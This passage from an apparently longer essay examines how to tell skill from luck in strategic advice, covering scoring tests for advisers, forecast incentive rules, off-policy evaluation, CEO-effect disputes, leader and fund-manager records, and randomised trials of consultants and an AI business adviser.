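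Now suppose that A yields 9 and B yields 1 in half the periods, that the values are reversed in the rest, and that only the adviser knows which is which. The board can do no better than flip a coin. The adviser names B when A is worth 9, and A when B is worth 9. In both cases the board scores −9 half the time and +1 half the time, an average of −4, so the observer correctly picks the adviser. If only the board knows which is which, it can keep its average at zero, and it wins ties. Babichenko proves that the test identifies the better-informed party for any number of actions, even if the options change from period to period.

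The adviser in this example wins by naming the worse action every time. An honest adviser who always named the better one would give the coin-flipping board an average of +4 and lose to it. The observer therefore needs to know that both parties are playing to win. That is a lot to assume about a human adviser, whose conscience might keep them from giving bad advice, and it would be hard to know whether a language model was trying to win or to help.

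The test may also need a very long record. In a version that ends after *T* periods, the proof's guarantee holds only if *T* is at least 16/δ⁴, where δ is the average amount per period by which a better-informed adviser can push the score below zero. For δ = 0.1, that is 160,000 periods. Bounds from proofs usually overstate the record needed, but no board makes even 160 strategic decisions.

### What the test costs the client

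A board that cared about results would take A every time and receive 9. Under the test, it takes A 10% of the time and receives an average of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8.

Babichenko proves that with two actions, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of the results the board could have achieved. The board would reach half even by choosing at random.

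The proof uses a safe action and a risky one. Suppose the safe action always pays 100 and the risky one pays either 1 or 1,000,000. If the chance of the million is 1%, the risky action is worth about 10,000, and the board has to take it at least about half the time to keep half of what it could earn. If the chance is zero, the board should never take it. But any scoring test that identifies the better-informed party and doesn't do even worse on results forces the board to choose at random between the two actions, taking the risky one with probability 1/(1 + *L*). *L* is never negative, and it is linear in the chance of success because an expected score is a weighted average. *L* therefore can't rise much as that chance falls from 1% to zero. A board that takes the risky action half the time when it is worth 10,000 must take it at least 49.7% of the time when it is worth 1.

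The theorem doesn't cover tests that treat some periods differently from others. The observer could run the matching test only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and in all the others raise the board's chance of winning when results are good. Only 100 of the first 10,000 periods would be tests. Babichenko shows that in the long run this method barely worsens the client's results and identifies the better-informed party with a probability as close to 1 as desired. A board that makes 25 strategic decisions would get five test periods.

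### When one side moves first

The matching test fails when the adviser speaks before the client decides, as advisers usually do, because the client can always match the advice. It also fails when the adviser speaks after the decision, as an opposition usually does, because the adviser can always name a different action. Babichenko proves that no other scoring test works in general either. Roughly, the score would have to change sign exactly where one action's expected result overtakes the other's, but it can depend only on the result of the action taken.

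There is an exception when one action is safe, meaning that everyone knows its payoff. Suppose the appliance maker knows that staying at home is worth €10 million, and the adviser speaks first. If the firm stays at home, the score is zero. If it enters, the score is the adviser's regret, which the observer can calculate. An adviser who said "enter" before a loss of €25 million has a regret of 10 − (−25) = €35 million. One who said "stay" before a gain of €50 million has a regret of €40 million, and one who said "enter" before that gain has a regret of −€40 million. The observer picks the board if the average score is above zero, and the adviser otherwise.

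Here a better-informed adviser can win by giving good advice, which keeps the expected regret at zero or below. A better-informed board wins by entering Brazil whenever it knows the advice is wrong. It does this even when the adviser wrongly says "enter", so that the loss puts the mistake on record. When the adviser is right to say "enter", the board stays out.

If the board moves first, no scoring test works, even with a safe action. Like anyone who criticises a cautious decision after the fact, the adviser may know that staying at home was a mistake but can't show it, because nobody will see what entry would have brought.

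A firm could restore simultaneous choice by sealing the AI's recommendation until the board has voted. This would make the matching test possible, but the board would have to make real decisions without the advice it was paying for.

### Advisers who say what they think

Babichenko shows that it can be impossible to judge between two people even when they ignore the test and choose what they think best. In the example, two opposite situations leave identical records. A safe action yields 2 and a risky one yields 1 or 3, so the risky action is better whenever its chance of yielding 3 is above 50%. Each row of the table describes a third of all periods, and the percentages are each party's estimate of the chance that the risky action yields 3.

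| Board takes | Adviser recommends | Estimates if the adviser knows more | Estimates if the board knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Board 40%, adviser 0% | Board 40%, adviser 40% |
| Safe | Risky | Board 40%, adviser 80% | Board 40%, adviser 60% |
| Risky | Risky | Board 80%, adviser 80% | Board 80%, adviser 60% |

In both situations, the observer sees the same two choices and sees the risky action pay 3 in 80% of the periods when the board takes it. The dispute is over the periods when the board plays safe against the adviser's recommendation. The risky action would have paid 3 in 80% of those periods in one situation and 40% in the other, but the board never takes it then, so even an endless record wouldn't settle the dispute. Two parties who play to win are easier to judge because a board that is trying to win takes some actions it thinks are worse, which produces results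 that an honest board never would.

Babichenko also describes changes that would make honest behaviour informative. If the two parties took turns making the decisions, the observer could compare their results directly. Alternatively, both could forecast the result of whatever the board does, and the observer could pick the party whose forecasts had the smaller squared error. In the example above, a better-informed adviser would only tie with the board, because both say 80% whenever the board takes the risky action. The rule would therefore have to break ties in the adviser's favour. Babichenko concludes that the public should ask its leaders to forecast the results of their own decisions, and remarks that astute politicians often prefer to talk about what would have happened otherwise.

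### Paying for honest forecasts

Forecasts help only if the adviser has a reason to make them honestly. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an energy company that asks an expert for the chances that solar and wind will be profitable, then invests in whichever looks better. The current forecast is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company pays the expert for improving on the current forecast, using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which honest probabilities earn the best expected score. It can score only the forecast for the option it picks.

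If the expert reports honestly, wind looks better and the company invests in it. The expert then earns nothing, because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the expert claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The lie cuts the company's chance of a profit from 40% to 33%. Othman and Sandholm pointed out this problem in 2010 and showed that no scoring rule can make complete honesty the expert's single best policy if the client's choice involves no randomness. In simulations for *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), most learning agents ended up reporting much as they did when the choice was random, but some learned to understate selected forecasts.

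Chen and colleagues show that the company can fix this by giving every option some chance of being picked and dividing the expert's score by the chance of the option it picks. Suppose it picks the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An honest expert expects to gain 0.1 × (1/0.1) × 2/9 ≈ 0.22 from the solar correction. Lying about wind makes the company nine times as likely to pick solar but divides the score for the correction by nine, so the expected gain is still 0.22. The company may also pick wind and score the false forecast, which lowers the expert's score by 0.32 on average, so the liar expects to lose 0.10 overall. Chen and colleagues compare the client to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might pick any of them and gives more weight to the ones less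 likely to be picked.

The drawback, according to *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), is that the client must sometimes take an action that is forecast to do worse. The chance can be as small as 1%, but the company would then have to multiply the rare payment by 100. Chen and colleagues admit that a promise to act this way may not be credible. A board won't build a €25 million project it believes is a mistake just because a random draw selected it, although field trials can spread the same cost across many small firms by randomising the advice they receive.

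A client who refuses to randomise can offer one expert a share of the profit and always follow the recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, prove that any payment rule that never gives the expert a reason to recommend a worse action amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Such a rule can also induce the expert to reveal the expected value of the recommended action, but nothing more about what may happen. If the client also pays for accuracy, the expert has a reason to recommend actions with predictable results. Under the same quadratic scoring rule, an expert who recommends a certain failure and forecasts it correctly earns 1, while one who recommends the best action and honestly gives it an even chance of success earns 1/2.

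Paying several experts takes more care. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against letting them bet on the project's failure, since they could then gain from bad advice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that a zero-sum contest between experts can keep them from gaining by steering the client, even if the client always takes the action that looks best. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) offers another fix, scoring the forecasts against a stand-in result that the client's choice doesn't affect.

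All of these rules are about honesty, and an honest adviser can still be a bad one. A share in the Brazilian factory gives an ignorant adviser a reason to recommend the best option but doesn't help the adviser find it. The payout also depends on the same single noisy result from which the firm could learn so little about its adviser.

### Judging a plan from other people's decisions

Thousands of firms have already made strategic decisions, so perhaps a client could test an adviser on their records. Computer scientists call this off-policy evaluation, which means using data from one way of making decisions to estimate how another would have done. In the standard method, importance sampling, the analyst takes the probability that the new adviser would have made the choices in a recorded history and divides it by the probability that the actual decision-makers would. The analyst multiplies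 each history's result by this ratio, then averages. If the past decision-makers chose at random with known odds, and gave every option some chance, the estimate is right on average.

The number of firms needed doubles with each two-way choice in the plan. Suppose the adviser's plan for Brazil contains ten such choices, such as whether to build a factory or buy one and whether to sell under the firm's own name. A firm that flipped a coin for each choice would match the whole plan with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A matching history gets a weight of 1,024 and every other history gets zero. Collecting the 153 matching histories needed to tell a 60% success rate from 50% would take about 157,000 firms. With twenty choices, one history in 1,048,576 would match the plan.

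*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that, under some additional assumptions, the variance of the estimate must grow exponentially with the number of steps. Per-decision importance sampling is designed to reduce this variance. It weights each intermediate reward only by the choices that came before it, so an early reward can count even if later choices don't match. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that over a finite horizon this method and a related one don't necessarily have lower variance than the basic method. They also give conditions under which the variance of both methods grows much more slowly than exponentially. Per-decision weighting is poorly suited to strategy, because most of the reward arrives at the end.

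Coin-flipping firms are also the easiest case to analyse. Real managers choose for reasons that nobody records, so the analyst doesn't know the odds of each choice. The method also works better for conventional advisers. If managers took the adviser's preferred option 90% of the time at each of ten steps, 35% of histories would match the plan. If they took it 10% of the time, one history in ten billion would. An AI that was better than the best humans would presumably disagree with them at some important points, and those are the points where the records contain the fewest examples of its preferred choice.

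### Assumptions that strategy breaks

Even the encouraging theorems rely on conditions that strategic decisions don't meet. In Babichenko's model, periods are independent and each result is known immediately, whereas a factory in Brazil takes years to pay off and changes what the firm can do next. Babichenko expects delay to make the observer's task harder, so the negative results would still hold. Everyone in the model also agrees on what a good result is, but citizens often disagree about whether a war or a trade policy turned out well.

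In the models, both parties have the same fixed list of actions. Some of the best strategic advice adds an option nobody had considered, such as licensing the brand to a Brazilian manufacturer instead of entering Brazil or staying at home. The record of earlier choices contains no trials of the new option.

The theorem assumes that one party knows everything the other knows, and this assumption may matter most when the adviser is an AI. A language model may have read far more about Brazilian tax law than anyone on the board, while the board knows which of its managers would agree to move to São Paulo. Neither is better informed in Babichenko's sense, so the theorem doesn't show which of them the test would pick. Which of them has the better record might also change from one decision to the next, depending on whether tax or staffing mattered more.

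## Track records of executives, political leaders, generals and fund managers

Researchers have used decades of results from firms, funds and governments to study whether it matters who is in charge. Whether a particular leader was good is a separate question, and the same records can leave it unsettled. Suppose someone flips 10,000 coins ten times each, and half the coins are fair while the other half land heads 60% of the time. The number of heads per coin will vary more than it would if all the coins were alike, which shows that the coins differ. But a coin that lands heads eight times still has a 27% chance of being fair.

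Leaders' records also reflect much more than their strategic decisions. As well as choosing a strategy, a chief executive hires, motivates and negotiates, which an adviser does not do. So even a clear finding that some leaders get better results would be only indirect evidence about strategic advice.

### How researchers measure a chief executive's effect

Most studies of the "CEO effect" start from return on assets, a firm's profit for the year divided by the value of what it owns. They then use variance decomposition to divide the variation in returns among its possible sources. A statistical model first predicts each firm's return from the calendar year alone, which captures booms and recessions. Researchers then add the firm's industry, the firm itself and finally the chief executive, one at a time, and record how much more of the variation the model explains at each step. The CEO effect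 is the increase at the last step. Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?*, quote typical figures from a 2007 study of US firms: 4% for the year, 12% for the industry, 19% for the firm and 13% for the chief executive, with 52% unexplained.

The order of the steps matters because a chief executive's tenure overlaps with everything else about the firm. In *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, Quigley and Graffin (2017) entered chief executives first instead of last, and the share credited to chief executives rose from 18% to 52.8%.

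The last step also picks up luck. Suppose the appliance maker has two chief executives who serve four years each, and its profits are pure noise. Average profits under the two will still differ a little. Across many such firms, that difference accounts for one-seventh of the variation, or about 14%, which the method would count as a CEO effect even though the chief executives made no difference.

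### The dispute over chance

Fitza measured this inflation in a 2014 study, which he describes in *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017). He kept the firms, industries and tenures from a real data set but replaced the profits with independent random numbers. According to Quigley and Graffin, the real profits gave a CEO effect of 17.7%, and the random ones gave an average of 13.3% over 100 trials. Fitza subtracted 13.8%, the top of the range for chance, to get 3.9%. He estimated that the effect clearly distinguishable from chance was between 3.9% and 5.0%.

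Quigley and Graffin reply that Fitza overstated the role of chance, and a rough calculation from their sample of 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms, over 20,348 firm-years, supports them. Adding chief executives to a model that already has an average for each firm adds 2,228 parameters (3,627 − 1,399). Fitting that many parameters to random data should explain about 2,228/20,348 ≈ 11% of the variation, and when Quigley and Graffin repeated Fitza's test with random profits, they got 11.0%. Random profits are all noise, but only about half of the variation in the real data is, so chance should account for about 6 of the 18 percentage points they measured for chief executives, leaving 12. Quigley and Graffin get a similar figure, 13.0%, from adjusted R-squared, a standard correction for the number of variables. The same correction gives 0% on the random data.

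They also tried a multilevel model, which estimates how much CEOs' contributions vary instead of fitting a separate average to each CEO. It gave a CEO effect of 21.8% with real profits and 0.1% with random ones.

These corrections work for luck that is independent from year to year, but some luck lasts longer. Quigley and Graffin mention chief executives who benefit from a product developed under a predecessor, and Mary Barra of General Motors, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches. Lasting luck increases the variation among chief executives, which is what the method measures. Quigley and Graffin expect such events to cancel out over many chief executives, since luck can hide a distinctive performance as easily as it can create one, but they cancel out only in the average. If skill and lasting luck are independent and each has a standard deviation of two points, chief executives'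 results will have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points. The variance would be twice what skill alone produces, and all of it would be attributed to the chief executives.

In the example of two four-year tenures, the CEO effect that noise produces rises from 14% to about 30% if half of each year's luck carries over into the next. In his 2017 reply, Fitza finds more generally that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method researchers use.

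### Tests that allow for lasting luck

In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) test whether leaders affect results without modelling luck. They measure how much of the variation in results the leaders' identities explain, then shuffle the order in which each firm's leaders served, keeping each tenure unbroken and the same length, and measure again. They repeat the shuffle many times and count how often a shuffled order explains more than the real one. A six-year boom inflates the figures for real and shuffled orders alike. But if leaders differ, results should shift at the dates when leaders really changed, so the real order should explain more. In the smallest possible case, leader A serves for two years and then leader B for one. The only other order puts A in years two and three, so the test depends on whether year two's result is closer to year one's or year three's.

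When Berry and Fowler shuffled US mayors into the wrong years, the mayors still appeared to explain 61% of the variation in local employment, about the same as in the right years.

They applied the test to nearly 600 large US firms between 1970 and 2015. True tenures explained 13.6% of the variation in return on assets, and shuffled tenures explained 14.7% on average. Of nine measures, including investment and debt, only cash holdings passed the usual 5% threshold, and nine independent tests would produce at least one pass by chance 37% of the time. Judging by Berry and Fowler's simulations, the test would very probably have detected an effect as large as the 21.8% from the multilevel model.

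Other recent studies differ on the size of the CEO effect. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, used a multilevel model that accounts for lasting luck. They call the recent very large estimates spurious but find no support for the claim that the effect is nearly indistinguishable from chance. One source of large estimates is a technique called "CEO in context", which Hambrick and Quigley (2014) introduced in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*. When Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023) applied it to 33,996 firm-years in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, it attributed about a third of the variance to chief executives, even after a correction for the number of variables. The share was smaller for those with long tenures, as one would expect if part of it is luck that averages out.

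Using 60 years of data on 1,015 US firms, Quigley and Hambrick found that the share of variation in return on assets attributed to the CEO doubled from 7.8% in 1950–1969 to 15.7% in 1990–2009. Chief executives may have become more important, but the unexplained share also doubled, from 22.9% to 46.7%, which left more room for chance to raise the estimated CEO effect. Chance probably isn't the whole explanation, because the unexplained share was already 46.4% in 1970–1989, when the CEO effect was only 10.8%.

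Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle report in *CEO Effects on Firm Value and Its Components* that CEOs have large and statistically significant effects on firms' market value and profits. The significance isn't conclusive, because Berry and Fowler's simulations show that a standard significance test finds leader effects too often when results carry over from year to year.

A board hiring a chief executive wants to predict results it hasn't seen yet. Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, tested whether information about the chief executive improves such predictions, using data on 1,245 firms and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years. They trained models on part of the data and checked their predictions on the rest. The information didn't substantially improve predictions in any of nearly 100 versions. A seminar abstract, *Contextualized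 CEO Effect*, responds that the useful information is in text, such as biographies and descriptions of the firm's situation. Adding this text raised the share of variation explained in unseen data by 3.54 percentage points.

Both sides of the original dispute accept that the raw CEO effect mixes leadership with chance and that short tenures make the two hard to separate. Leadership could matter even if the effect is small. Berry and Fowler point out that if all firms hire equally able CEOs, the differences between CEOs disappear, but replacing one of them with a random person could still do harm.

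The disagreement greatly changes how much credit a board should give one chief executive. In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model, chief executives' contributions have a variance of 13.7 squared percentage points and yearly noise has a variance of 32.0. Fitza puts the average tenure at four years, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. Averaging over four years reduces the noise variance to 32.0/4 = 8.0, so chief executives account for 13.7/(13.7 + 8.0) ≈ 63% of the variation in four-year records. One who beat expectations by five points a year should get credit for about 3.2 of them. If the true effect is Fitza's 3.9% of total variance, or about 2.4, and the rest of the 13.7 is luck that persists from year to year, the share falls to 11% and the credit to about 0.6 points.

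### Firms that stay on top

Firms outlast their chief executives, so their records are longer. Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, ranked the performance of US companies by percentile for each year from 1965 to 2008. They modeled luck as a Markov chain, in which a firm's chances of reaching each percentile next year depend only on its percentile this year. A firm that reaches the top may therefore stay near it for a while without any special advantage. More firms sustained high performance than the model predicted, so some probably had an advantage beyond luck. But luck alone produced enough long runs in the model to mislead many observers.

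Deloitte's *You should be so lucky*, a popular account by one of the study's authors, puts the threshold for standing out from luck at ten or more years in the top 10%. Fewer than 350 of over 25,000 companies had records that stood out. Many books on successful companies use ten years of data or less.

A shorter run of success proves little. *Lucky or Good?* (2010), a blog post summarising an early version of the research, reports that among more than 850 firms with eleven years of data, 45 finished in the top tenth in at least five of the eleven years. Luck alone would have produced about 37. Even if the extra eight firms were all truly better, a random pick from the 45 would have only an 18% chance of being one of them. The extra eight could also be due to luck, since the standard deviation of such a count is about six if firms' results are independent.

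*Good, great, or lucky?* (2010) compares firms with their peers over 45 years. On the unrealistic assumption that one year's luck doesn't affect the next, at most 1,076 firms show moderately strong evidence of superior performance for five years or more. When the analysis allows luck to carry over, the best estimate falls to 262 firms, or 0.5% of the total.

None of this shows why those firms did well. A patent or a famous brand can keep a company ahead of its competitors for ten years under three chief executives, whatever strategies they choose.

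### Fund managers

Skill is much easier to look for in fund management. Results arrive every month, many managers face the same market, and an index fund's return is roughly what an investor would have earned without the manager.

Researchers usually measure a fund's alpha, its return beyond what its exposure to common market risks would have earned. The economist John Cochrane explains in his notes how to compare the spread of alphas across funds with the spread that luck would produce. If a fund's yearly alpha has a standard deviation of six percentage points, luck alone should give funds' ten-year averages a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If the averages are more spread out than this, some managers must be better than others.

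Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross‐Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, used simulations to make this comparison for actively managed US equity funds from 1984 to 2006. As a group, the funds performed close to the market before costs, and investors trailed it by roughly the amount of those costs. Few funds seemed to have enough skill to cover what they charged. After adding the costs back, they found evidence of skill among the very best results and of a lack of skill among the very worst.

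Some fund managers seem to be better than others, but investors have trouble picking them because bad managers who got lucky also rank at the top. According to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*, Fama and French expect low-cost index funds to do about as well as a portfolio of the top 3% of active funds.

Even with data this good, whether researchers find skill depends on the statistical method. Harvey and Liu (2022) show in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* that Fama and French's method can fail to detect skill even when some funds earn large returns from it. A rival method by Kosowski and colleagues too often detects skill when no fund has any.

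### National leaders

Countries sometimes change leaders for reasons unrelated to the economy, such as a leader's death from illness or accident. According to Berry and Fowler, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 such deaths in office in 2005, drawn from 130 countries since 1945. They compared growth in each leader's last two years with growth in the successor's first two. Growth changed more than would be expected by chance, which suggests that the leader mattered. The effect appeared in autocracies but not in democracies.

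A leader's sudden death can also disrupt a country, whoever takes over. Besley and colleagues later found that annual growth was 0.2 percentage points lower on average in the five years after such deaths. If successors were on average as good as the leaders they replaced, disruption probably explains at least part of this fall.

Berry and Fowler's shuffling test can estimate leaders' effects without relying on their deaths. In data from 1876 to 2010, national leaders explained 27.5% of the variation in economic growth, against an average of 24.4% after shuffling, and only three of 1,000 shuffles produced a higher figure than the actual data. They calculate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, nearly the same as Jones and Olken's results imply.

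They also attribute 24% of the variation to leaders, but this figure isn't comparable with the CEO effects above. In their simulations, leader effects with a standard deviation one-ninth that of the noise count as 10% of the variation, although they make up only about 1% of the variance. Converted to a share of variance in the same way, 24% becomes about 9%.

Findings differ on where leaders matter most. Berry and Fowler found effects in countries that had switched between autocracy and democracy, weaker evidence in permanent autocracies, and almost none in permanent democracies. Easterly and Pennings used a growth model to estimate each leader's contribution and found that these contributions vary at least as much in democracies as in autocracies. If Berry and Fowler are right, the reason may be that democracies choose leaders of more similar quality.

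Berry and Fowler found that US governors affect state revenue, federal aid and property crime, but found little sign that they affect income or employment. They found no clear effect of mayors on anything they measured. The results for governors suggest that leaders' influence is easier to detect in what they control directly, such as taxes, than in the distant results a strategy aims for.

### Picking out one good leader

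Neither Jones and Olken's test nor the shuffling test identifies which leaders were good. Berry and Fowler separately tried to identify good coaches in the National Football League (NFL), where they had found clear coach effects. Bill Belichick had coached the New England Patriots for 17 seasons by 2016, and his teams' chance of winning a game was 18 percentage points higher than an average coach's against the same opponents.

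Someone in a large league will always have the best record, so Berry and Fowler estimated how often luck would give at least one coach in a league a record as good as Belichick's. They simulated 10,000 leagues in which all coaches were equally good, successful coaches were more likely to keep their jobs, and good or bad form carried over between seasons. Only five of these leagues produced a 17-season record that good. This is strong evidence that Belichick was better than average, though the test can't separate his contribution from that of Tom Brady, his quarterback for most of those seasons.

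No coach's first four seasons were enough to rule out luck at the 5% level. Paul Brown was the first to pass, after five seasons with Cleveland. The best first season on record was Adam Walsh's with the Rams in 1945, but 62% of the simulated leagues contained a first season at least as good. Walsh had a poor second season and never coached in the league again.

A football season has many games with clear winners, but the appliance maker's chief executive may make only one decision as large as the one about Brazil in five years. Berry and Fowler conclude that it will usually be hard to tell talent from luck when an elected leader has served only one four-year term.

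### Generals

Generals could be ranked in the same way, since battles also have winners. An analyst could predict the winner of each battle from the sizes of the two armies, then credit generals who won more battles than predicted. Generals who often won with the smaller army would rank high.

But the size of an army doesn't reflect its training, supplies or weapons, and a general who inherits a good army keeps that advantage in battle after battle, much as a chief executive benefits from a predecessor's product. Correcting for size also removes some of the skill that the ranking should measure, because bringing a larger force to the battlefield may be the best strategic decision a general ever makes.

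Generals also have some choice about when to fight. One who attacks only weak opponents will have a good record. Whether that record reflects good strategy or easy victories depends on what else the general could have done. A count of victories also leaves out the times a general made the enemy retreat without a battle.

Survival distorts the records further. Suppose every battle is a coin flip and rulers dismiss generals after their first defeat. Only one general in 16 will fight a fifth battle, and everyone who does will have won at least four out of five. Comparing successive commanders of the same army would remove some of the effect of its lasting advantages, but dismissals after defeats distort that comparison too. Berry and Fowler warn that their shuffling test can mislead when results decide who stays in charge.

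Even a fair ranking of generals would measure their skill at winning battles, whereas strategy is about winning wars. Hannibal won famous victories over Rome in Italy, but Carthage lost the war.

### AI systems with real money

The track record of an AI system that trades with real money or runs a small business has the same problems of luck and selection. Suppose an AI trader beats the market by an average of five percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20 points. In a one-month contest, its expected lead is only 0.4 points. If eight traders with no skill have equally variable and independent results, the best of them should finish about eight points ahead of the market.

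Developers can run many copies of an AI, which nobody can do with a chief executive. Fifty copies of an AI trader run over the same month would show how much its results depend on randomness in its own choices, but all fifty would share the market's luck that month. The length of a trial, the number of separate runs and the spread of their results therefore matter more than the winning trader's profit.

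Small businesses would be better for trials than trading accounts, because a hundred shops in different towns are less exposed to the same luck, and an owner could randomly assign the shops to an AI or to human managers. But most of a shopkeeper's decisions differ from strategic ones, because a shopkeeper can reverse a bad price within a day and see the effect on sales within a week.

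## Experiments that supply the missing comparison

Researchers can't see what a firm would have earned by rejecting the advice it took, but they can measure what advice is worth on average by giving it to some firms at random and withholding it from others. Economists have run such trials with human consultants and, since 2023, with AI advisers. They have also found cases where something close to chance settled a strategic choice.

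### How randomising replaces the counterfactual

Suppose 400 firms are considering entering Brazil, 100 in each of the four situations the appliance maker might have been in. Entering would change each firm's results by +€40 million, −€30 million, −€35 million and +€35 million in the four situations respectively, an average gain of €2.5 million. Nobody knows which firm is in which situation.

If a coin flip decides which firms enter, each half will contain about 50 firms of each kind. The entrants will earn an average of (50 + 50 − 25 − 25)/4 = €12.5 million, and those that stay at home will earn (10 + 80 + 10 − 60)/4 = €10 million. The difference of €2.5 million is the true average effect, even though we observe only one of each firm's two possible results. If the firms had chosen for themselves, the difference would also have reflected which kinds of firm like to expand.

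Randomising doesn't remove noise. With 400 firms, chance typically shifts the difference between the groups by about €4 million, more than the effect. Detecting an effect this small 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would take about 6,400 firms.

To test an adviser, researchers have to randomise the advice and leave the decision to the client. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from 50% takes about 305 firms per adviser, but that assumes a ten-point gap across all cases. If an AI and a human strategist give the same advice to 80% of firms, and the AI is ten points better on the rest, the overall gap is only two points and the trial needs about 7,700 firms per adviser. In a better design, researchers would ask both advisers about every firm and randomise the advice only where the two disagree. This would require 610 disagreements, so about 3,050 firms should be enough.

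Clients may also ignore the advice. The basic measure is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference in outcomes between everyone offered the advice and everyone not offered it. Suppose the offer raises the success rate by four percentage points, and 40% of firms act differently because of it. The effect on those firms is then 4/0.4 = 10 percentage points, provided that the offer did not affect the outcomes of the other 60%.

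### Management consultants

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports the best-known trial of consulting, which covered 28 cotton-weaving plants near Mumbai belonging to 17 firms. Eleven of the firms received the full treatment, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. An international consultancy spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the trial, then four months helping the treated plants introduce 38 standard practices, such as analysing quality defects daily and tracking stock.

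Output in the treated plants rose by 9.4% relative to the others, and productivity rose by 16.6%. In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) estimated that annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant, roughly doubling. Because 17 firms is a tiny sample, they also used a shuffling test, much as Berry and Fowler did with leaders. The test counts how many of the 12,376 ways to pick 11 firms out of 17 would have produced a gap as large as the real one.

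After the diagnosis, the consultants also gave the control plants a detailed analysis and a list of recommendations, and these plants adopted an extra 12% of the 38 practices. The treated plants, which also had four months of help carrying out the recommendations, adopted an extra 38%. The trial therefore measured the value of that help more than the value of the advice. An AI that only writes recommendations provides something similar to what the control plants received.

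When the researchers returned in 2017, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. The control plants had dropped some too, so the gap between the groups was still about 20 percentage points. Output per worker was 35% higher in the treated firms. Bloom and colleagues note that in two other studies, smaller firms that received lighter consulting gradually gave up the new practices within three years.

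In *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018) randomly chose 150 of 432 firms in the Mexican state of Puebla for subsidised consulting. They matched each chosen firm with one of nine local consultancies, whose staff met the owner for four hours a week over a year. The full price averaged $11,856 per firm, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, and the smallest firms paid 10% of it.

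Access to consulting raised productivity and return on assets. Even five years after the programme, the firms offered consulting had about 50% more employees than they would have had without the offer. The researchers measured this from social security records, without surveying anyone. The appliance maker has to wait equally long for its result in Brazil.

The Mexican result is evidence that consulting helped these firms on average, but not of which of the nine consultancies was good. Each had about 17 clients, far too few to separate skill from luck, and a fair ranking would also require assigning clients to consultancies at random. In India, most of the consultants' changes, such as holding daily quality meetings, were easier to reverse than a strategic decision and showed results within months.

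### Teaching entrepreneurs to test their ideas

Arnaldo Camuffo, Alfonso Gambardella and colleagues ran an experiment closer to strategy, with founders who were still deciding what business to be in. In the trial, published in 2020, 116 Italian start-ups received the same amount of training in the same tools, such as customer interviews and early prototypes. Of these, 59 also learned to work like scientists. They stated a theory of why customers would buy, derived hypotheses from it and decided beforehand what result would count against each hypothesis. Over about a year, these firms earned more revenue than the others and were more likely to switch to a different idea.

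In 2024 the same group published a larger study of four trials and 759 firms. Treated founders again earned more on average and were more likely to abandon their ideas altogether. Gambardella's page at Bocconi University presents the trials as proof that people who use theories and tests make better decisions.

Both groups had trainers, tools and attention, so the comparison isolates the method of reasoning. A trial comparing an AI with a human strategist could use the same design. But revenue doesn't capture the main benefit of abandoning a bad idea, which is avoiding losses, because a founder who quits has no later revenue to record. The trials also tested a way of making decisions, not whether anyone can give good answers to particular strategic questions.

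### AI advice to small businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested an AI adviser on businesses in Kenya. They gave 322 entrepreneurs a WhatsApp assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. Another 318 received a business guide. The typical participant was 26 and had been in business for a year, and the businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food stalls. The main outcome was an index of self-reported revenue and profit over the next two months.

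Otis and colleagues found no clear average effect. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the AI, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit, with *p*-values of 0.02 for the low performers and 0.09 for the high performers after a correction for testing several effects at once.

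Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. According to a 2024 draft of the study, low performers cut prices and bought advertising, generic suggestions that could easily lose money. High performers chose specific ideas, such as another source of power during blackouts or a car-wash detergent that customers wanted. The average entrepreneur received nearly two dozen suggestions, so choosing well among them mattered a lot.

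A trial like this one tests an adviser together with its clients. An AI that makes many good and many bad suggestions may be worth having for a board that can tell them apart, but it may damage a firm whose managers can't. Anyone who claims that an AI gives better strategic advice than people therefore has to specify who will be using it.

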